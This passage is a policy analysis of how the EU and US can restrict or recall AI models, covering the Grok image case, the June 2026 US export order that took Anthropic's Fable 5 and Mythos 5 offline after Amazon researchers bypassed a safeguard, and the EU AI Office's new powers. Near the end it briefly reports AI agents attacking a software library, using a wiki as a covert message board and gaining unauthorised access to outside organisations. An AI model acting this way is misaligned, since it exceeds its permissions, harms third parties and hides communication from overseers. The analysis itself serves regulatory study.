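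The Commission apparently never used the power. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) lists investigations, preliminary findings, fines and compliance plans, but no interim measures. Vergnolle's account in December treats the investigation as still open, 311 days after it began, and mentions no interim order. This is probably because X had changed the feature 12 days before the case opened. According to PPC Land, the Commission had said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments". X's change is a defensible reason for not acting in late January, but it does not explain why the Commission did not act in the weeks before the change.

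When the Commission opened the case, national regulators also lost their own DSA powers over the suspected breach, as they do whenever the Commission takes one up. National authorities can still order the removal of particular illegal images. A Commission official quoted in IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* called this the fastest tool and said platforms could act on such orders "within hours". But authorities would have had to identify the images one by one, while Grok was producing millions of them.

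The DSA also requires a platform to send the Commission a risk assessment before it adds a feature that critically changes its risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Even a proper filing would not have delayed the feature, because the DSA has no waiting period like the 30-day wait for drug trials.

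### Days, weeks and no order at all

| Authority and service | Starting point | Restriction in force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 | 11 days |
| Ireland, X's training data | Court application, 6 August 2024 | 9 August 2024 | 3 days |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Garante's questions, 28 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 2 days |
| Indonesia, Grok | Image editing, late December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
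| Malaysia, Grok | Image editing, late December 2025 | 11 January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| United Kingdom, Grok | Image editing, late December 2025 | None in January | – |
| European Union, Grok | Image editing, late December 2025 | None reported by December 2026 | – |

The response times are measured from different starting points, and Ireland's makes its regulator look faster, but these authorities were still much quicker than the competition authorities that dealt with WhatsApp. In Italy one official could sign an order before hearing OpenAI's defence, and in Ireland a judge would not let X use an adjournment to continue the disputed conduct. Britain and the EU also had interim powers, so they chose not to issue an order.

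### Dangers outside the rules

None of these laws fits the hypothetical model that writes attack code for hospital networks. A privacy authority could probably find grounds to investigate it, since nearly every large model learns from personal data. But any conditions the authority set for lifting a suspension would have to concern that data. If the developer published a privacy notice and let people object to the use of their data, the authority would have to let it back online, even though the model could still write attack code.

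Online-safety law has gaps even for illegal images. Ofcom said in February 2026 that it could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating them, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom could investigate X because people share content there.

The DSA reaches further, requiring the largest platforms to assess risks to public security as well. In a crisis, the Commission can require them to act against a serious threat to public security, but the company chooses the measures. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the DSA also sets a very high threshold for banning a platform outright, including the involvement of a court.

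These stricter duties apply only to services that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list, as a search engine, in August 2026, nearly four years after its launch. A new model released first to only twenty partners would fall far below the threshold.

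## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

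The models went offline about a day after officials heard of the suspected danger, roughly as fast as the FAA's grounding after the door-panel accident. But Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and the department relied on export law, which Congress and regulators had mostly designed for things that leave the country.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers could exploit them.

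Anthropic had notified the government of the upcoming release several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic also said in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

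Some officials were uneasy all the same. In the spring, Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to a growing list of organisations. The administration approved 111, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

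Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say this happened almost by accident, because Jassy already had a call with the White House about something else. If so, the fastest order yet against an AI model depended on chance. However, a source in Cai and Haslett's Politico article, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (2026), says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

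| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to discuss the model |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| About 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
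| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access for all users |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |

Anthropic's notice, preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), appeared 3 hours and 29 minutes after the letter. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that Amazon, which also hosts the models for its customers, followed 36 minutes later. If the last users lost access at 10 p.m., compliance took about 4 hours and 40 minutes. The invented hospital case allowed three hours for this step, which now looks slightly optimistic.

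Officials used the power quickly. They learned of the bypass within about two days of the release, decided in roughly another day and notified the company at once. The bigger delay came before the release, because officials who thought any bypass unacceptable could have asked for a postponement before 9 June, when no customer depended on Fable 5. Anthropic said publicly at launch that no safeguard was perfect and that people would probably find ways around this one. Officials instead intervened when it was most disruptive, after the company had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people.

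### Eighteen days under the order

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, wrote that weekend that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build those.

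Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the order on Friday 26 June, writing that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On Tuesday 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

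In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier the company had trained, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. For future models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised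 to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Some of this expanded the testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The classifier was new and is the clearest benefit of the order, although its value depends on how dangerous the bypass was.

The sequence also shows that the 90-minute deadline left Anthropic with withdrawal as its only practical option. Officials had asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, but training and testing a new classifier takes longer than an afternoon. If officials had instead asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 to a smaller group for two weeks, and made the fix a condition of wider access, they might have obtained the same classifier with much less disruption.

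### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department usually makes export rules in public, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bypass that process by sending an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The requirement binds immediately.

BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they are often a first step towards a public rule. BIS names an item and a suspicious buyer in those cases, but here it named two models and everyone who was not American or a lawful resident of the United States.

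Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach or serve the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

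Neither provision requires evidence that the company did anything wrong. BIS also does not have to show that harm is irreparable, whereas the European Commission must do so in a competition case. The letter cited the danger of military-intelligence use but gave no facts to support it, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of hostile countries, while the order covered Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner. A practical defence of the wider order is that a company that cannot verify nationality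 cannot keep out a Chinese intelligence officer who claims to be Canadian.

That officer could also claim to be American. The letter did not restrict Americans, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for all Americans, including hackers, with the bypass still in place. The order contained the suspected danger only because Anthropic could not comply more narrowly.

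Anthropic could apply for a licence through the bureau's website. That procedure suits a chipmaker with one doubtful customer, but it probably would not have worked for a consumer service. The talks in Washington soon mattered more than the licence process.

### Is using a model an export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model processes the request in a data centre and sends back an answer, but its weights stay where they are. If nothing controlled left the United States, the Commerce Department had no export to license.

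Export law covers intangible technology as well as physical goods. Showing controlled technical plans to a foreign engineer in California can count as a *deemed export* to the engineer's home country. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, bases the government's case on this principle, arguing that the controls have always reached intangible technology and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they are meant to cover.

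But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export law when no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

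The government has two better arguments than a general appeal to intangible technology. The first concerns *distillation*, in which someone sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough access lets a rival reproduce much of the model, then giving access is arguably a slow way of exporting it. The Harvard essay counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort.

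The other answer is based on what the model writes. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 wrote attack code for a user abroad, that information would cross the border. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised this possibility three days after the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that it covered all remote use.

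This argument about outputs seems more promising, but it supports a much narrower order, because most of what a model writes has nothing to do with controlled items. A rule against giving foreigners hacking-related answers would have resembled the classifier Anthropic eventually built. Lutnick instead placed controls on the models themselves, and did not identify any controlled item that they helped people develop or use.

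The order was easier to justify where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology. But as Rozenshtein pointed out, they were also among the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted them after two weeks.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that BIS lacked the power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to clarify an existing power rather than create a new one. Under the existing rules, though, the department was probably exceeding its authority over ordinary users. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on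 "very shaky legal ground".

### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, that officials wanted Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had done neither by Friday afternoon. They disagree about how much this mattered.

The government says a trusted partner of both sides showed that the safeguards could be bypassed, and that Anthropic refused to act. Sacks wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed they had "proof". Amodei, who joined three calls that day, told them they had misunderstood a narrow problem. One official said the government spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That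 Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and no details of the alleged threat. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

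Anthropic later admitted that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement did not mention. It then tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the demonstration.

If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

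Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the finding down, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the department, which had just forced the model offline because of the old safeguards.

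The officials had some reason to worry, however. Anthropic had itself described the model underneath Fable 5 as too dangerous for general release without safeguards. When a safeguard fails in a small way, it is impossible to be sure within a day that it will not fail more seriously. Nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock everything rather than one routine task, but that is easier to accept after two weeks of testing than on the first afternoon.

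*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. A government can restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something new, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach. The case for the second is that a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. The administration seemed to use both. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos, which fits the first approach. But the bypass had not shown anything beyond what those other models could do, so the order itself seems to fit the second.

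The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since Anthropic had vetted that model's users and deliberately given them fewer safeguards. Suspicion about who those users were would explain it better. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reasons for the decision. Hoefer notes that this claim rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it. When an authority does not state its reasons, it is very hard to judge whether it was right. On the public evidence, the government overestimated how serious this bypass was, though it may have had a separate, better reason that it did not disclose.

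### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, how much warning Anthropic had received and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies.

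Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary in charge of BIS, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July. He testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter.

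That explains why the order was quick, but it does not fully answer the legislators, who had asked about the steps for declaring something an emerging technology, not for granting a licence. Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the decision. He attributed the decision to an official assessment of what could happen if the model spread, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

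The only known lawsuit against the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers. Its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", on the grounds that AI moves so quickly that a company can never regain lost time. Legion also argued that no export rule covers access to a hosted model, and that the order interfered with the free flow of information.

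The court never decided *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government lifted the order a week after Legion filed, and the company dropped the case. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That legal question is therefore still open, and the department can send the same kind of letter again.

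The complaint about the lack of warning is only partly fair. Anthropic's chief executive spoke to senior officials three times before the letter arrived, so the company got more of a hearing than OpenAI did from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in 2023. Anthropic's customers got no hearing, but a restaurant's customers don't get one either when an inspector closes it.

The aftermath of the order is harder to defend. A food inspector's notice lapses in three days without an application to a court, and the SEC gets ten business days. Lutnick's order ran "until further notice", and he had not said in public what would end it. The letter that lifted the order also sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and promises no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, observes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

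Equal treatment is another problem. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite. Mythos may well have been the most capable hacking model available, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, concedes that another government might have done the same. But a published test would have let people check whether a company on better terms with the White House would have received the same letter.

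### From one order to a "voluntary" system

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Agencies were to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The executive order expressly did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

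A voluntary scheme looks less voluntary once the government has shown what it can do to a company that declines a request. OpenAI was the first company to face a request in this position. It had planned a broad release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. At the government's request, it began with the small group of partners described earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change with the words "Bad news", as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad release, which followed the next day.

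No letter forced OpenAI to wait, but the threat of one probably contributed to the delay. The company presented the limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government. Kessler told the House that any developer tempted to ignore the executive order's process now knows that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

The June order's most important effect may turn out to be the pause that followed it. The order came too late to hold back Fable 5, but two weeks later the government obtained a 13-day pause before the general release of an OpenAI model, when outsiders had barely started to depend on it. The pause worked like a short standstill, but unlike a merger review or the 30-day wait for drug trials, it had no legal deadline, so OpenAI could not know on 26 June whether it would last two weeks or two months.

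The framework could have set that deadline. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but declined to publish it. The tests that decide which models it covers are classified. A new developer therefore cannot look up whether its model is covered or what test result would delay a release, and customers cannot tell whether the government requested a delay because of a danger or for some other reason.

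## The European Union's power to restrict or recall an AI model

On 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the US order, the European Commission gained the power to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model, and to fine a developer that refuses. Its procedural rules also let it issue an interim order that keeps a model off the European market before it establishes a breach. Such an order could take effect about a week after the first warning at the earliest. By early December, as far as the public knows, the Commission had only asked developers for information.

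The Commission gets these powers from the AI Act and exercises them through its AI Office. They do not yet reach every model. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but today's frontier models were all released after August 2025.

### From an alert to an evaluation

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 90* covers alerts, *Article 91* covers information requests, *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers restrictions and recalls, and *Article 101* covers fines. The Commission can skip some of these stages.

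A warning might come from the scientific panel, which the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes as a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the voting rule, which requires at least a simple majority of the members. That means 31 people if every seat is filled, so the panel needs a quick way to vote. The AI Office can then choose whether to investigate, and it has no deadline. It can also act without an alert.

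Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and other information from a developer and set the deadline. If the information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can test the model. It can also test a model without requesting information first if it is investigating a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

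Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors' access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the inspectors looked at.

A business association objected to the March draft of these rules, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports. It argued that employee-level access means something different at every company, and that developers could not contest the terms before complying. The final rules keep employee-level access but require it to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

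### A request with a fine behind it

The Act's strongest power is mildly worded. Under Article 93, "where necessary and appropriate", the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, reduce a risk, or comply with basic duties such as documentation.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Act does not set this condition for asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Read literally, the Act requires the Commission to have more evidence to request a better safeguard than to request the model's withdrawal.

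A court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall anyway, because the recall must still be necessary and appropriate. But the arrangement is awkward in an emergency, since the milder remedy has to wait for the tests. The Commission might avoid this problem by asking for a partial restriction. In the hypothetical hospital case, it could ask the developer to limit access to its 20 existing partners until the safeguard works, which would prolong the staged release.

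The AI Office may choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests any measures. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June would have fitted this procedure quite well. A dialogue has no deadline, though, and the model stays available while it lasts.

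A developer that refuses an Article 93 request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives a ceiling of 1% for developers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the 3% ceiling for those offences too.

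The fine would be large, but imposing it would take time. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, give it access to the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply, up from 14 in the March draft. The developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in a sentence about calculating amounts, but does not clearly allow the Commission to impose one. The Commission may therefore be unable to impose daily penalties, as it can on Meta in the WhatsApp case. These articles also do not let it have internet providers block access to a model, as Indonesia did with Grok.

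### An interim power in the procedural rules

The AI Act contains no article on interim measures against general-purpose models. The Commission provided for them in Article 5(3) of its procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

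The damage does not have to be irreparable, and the measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This is the closest thing in EU law to a power to pause a frontier model's release.

The Commission can use this power against a dangerous model only if it can point to a suspected breach. The FAA did not need one to ground the 737-9. In the hospital case, the developer might have tested the model carefully, documented everything and still missed one prompt. The Commission's best argument would be that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and that such a serious safeguard failure suggests this developer did not. That would probably be enough for a prima facie finding, though the developer could reasonably answer that no safeguard is perfect.

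The legal basis of the interim power could also be challenged. The AI Act authorises the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations, and "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. Keeping a model off the market arguably falls under neither. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators left out of the Act, although they had written interim measures directly into the competition rules and the Digital Services Act. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, and that an interim order is only a temporary restriction. The developer seems to have the better argument, because Article 93 provides for requests, not the orders that the procedural rules allow.

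The rules also set no maximum length for an interim order and leave unclear whether the Commission can issue one after it has opened proceedings. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could still fine the developer if it sent an Article 93 request for the same restriction on the same day as the order and the developer refused the request.

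### How many days it would take

Developers normally have a right to reply before the Commission restricts a model. The AI Act provision on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page gives them the same hearing rights that *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets for products such as toasters and toys. They have ten working days to reply, but in urgent cases the hearing takes place after the restriction, with a prompt review.

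No other legal minimum applies before an interim order. The table below shows how the rules apply to the hospital case, with general release on day 10.

| Step, in days | Interim order, hearing afterwards | Interim order, hearing first | Evaluation, then a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the AI Office | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gathering evidence | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Drafting and approval | 3 | 3 | 5 |
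| Developer's time to reply | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Considering the reply | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Notification and compliance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 24 | 45 |
| Measured against day 10 | 2 days to spare | 14 days late | 35 days late |

The law sets only the 14 days for a reply (ten working days plus weekends). The other figures are optimistic guesses, which assume that the partner hands over the prompt, officials work through the weekend, the breach is fairly clear and the developer obeys at once. The 21 days for an evaluation include four to consult the AI Board and demand access, three for the developer to provide it and 14 for testing. Requesting the model's withdrawal without an evaluation would take about as long as an interim order.

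If the developer refuses a request, the Commission might need two weeks to write its preliminary findings, must allow 21 days for a reply and might need two more weeks to decide, which adds 49 days. In the slowest column, the Commission would impose the fine on day 94, when the model could still be on sale.

Eight days is best treated as the minimum the Commission would need. It took 187 days to issue its interim order against Meta. Even its first formal questions, which required no finding against anyone, came 22 days after it gained its AI Act powers. Officials using a legally doubtful power for the first time would also want the developer's answer on file before a court examined their order. The middle column's estimate of about three and a half weeks seems more realistic, even if everyone hurries.

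### National bans on AI systems

National authorities have their own provisional power, but it covers AI systems, meaning the products people use, and not the models that run them. For example, a medical chatbot is a system even if it runs on another company's general-purpose model.

*Article 79*, as published by the European Commission, requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is dangerous. If the system breaks the AI Act, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system in its country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

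This process is firmer than Article 93 in one respect, because an authority that gets no adequate response must impose a ban rather than make another request. But the authority must first evaluate the system and give the company time to correct it, so the process suits an unsafe product better than an emergency that lasts a few days.

It also has limited use at present. Wilson Sonsini notes that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Christoph wrote in May that the amendment would also give the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Italy could not then use Article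 79 to repeat its 2023 order against ChatGPT.

### Models that have not reached the market

The AI Act's reach is least certain just before a model is released, when a pause would be most useful. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It also defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market (Springlex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*). A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that a company's duties might therefore not fully cover a model that exists only inside the company. Its example is the model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, which it describes as an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

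The Commission can argue that it may act before a model is released. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so a developer that hid such a model could break the Act before anyone used it. The interim rule also refers to "preventing" a model from being made available, which suggests that the Commission expects to act in advance. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not state this.

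The outcome of the hospital case could depend on where the 20 partners are based. A model reaches the EU market when its developer first supplies it for distribution or use there. If one of the partners is European, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market and that every duty applies. If all 20 are American, the developer can answer that nothing has reached Europe yet and that the Commission must wait until day 10. A developer could therefore avoid early scrutiny by leaving Europeans out of its preview, and European hospitals would lose early access without gaining any protection.

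### The Commission's first four months

The Commission's account of the new powers describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss risk controls with a company, as a "first tool of choice". The AI Office will use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

Such talks are a sensible way to supervise companies day to day. They give officials some of the familiarity that bank examiners have with their banks, and could shorten evidence-gathering in an emergency. But they do not stop a developer from releasing a model, and a developer with a release date has little reason to finish them early.

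The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that week that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 developers, mainly companies with which the AI Office had no informal contact.

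More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and on 11 September researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software library service. Asked about the agents that day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

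A threat sometimes works faster than any procedure, as it did with TikTok Lite. Regnier gave a much vaguer warning, naming no model, setting no deadline and making no demand that OpenAI or Anthropic could meet.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. By then the Hugging Face intrusion was about three months old, and legal experts still disagreed about whether the Act applied to it.

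Under draft rules also released that month, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The rules would give the Commission more time to fine a developer but would not help it stop a model sooner. No Article 93 request, interim order or fine had become public by early December.

Opinions of the AI Office differ partly because some people judge it by its legal powers and others by its resources. Christoph counts its powers among "the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI, but considers the office badly understaffed. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a company blog post", and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

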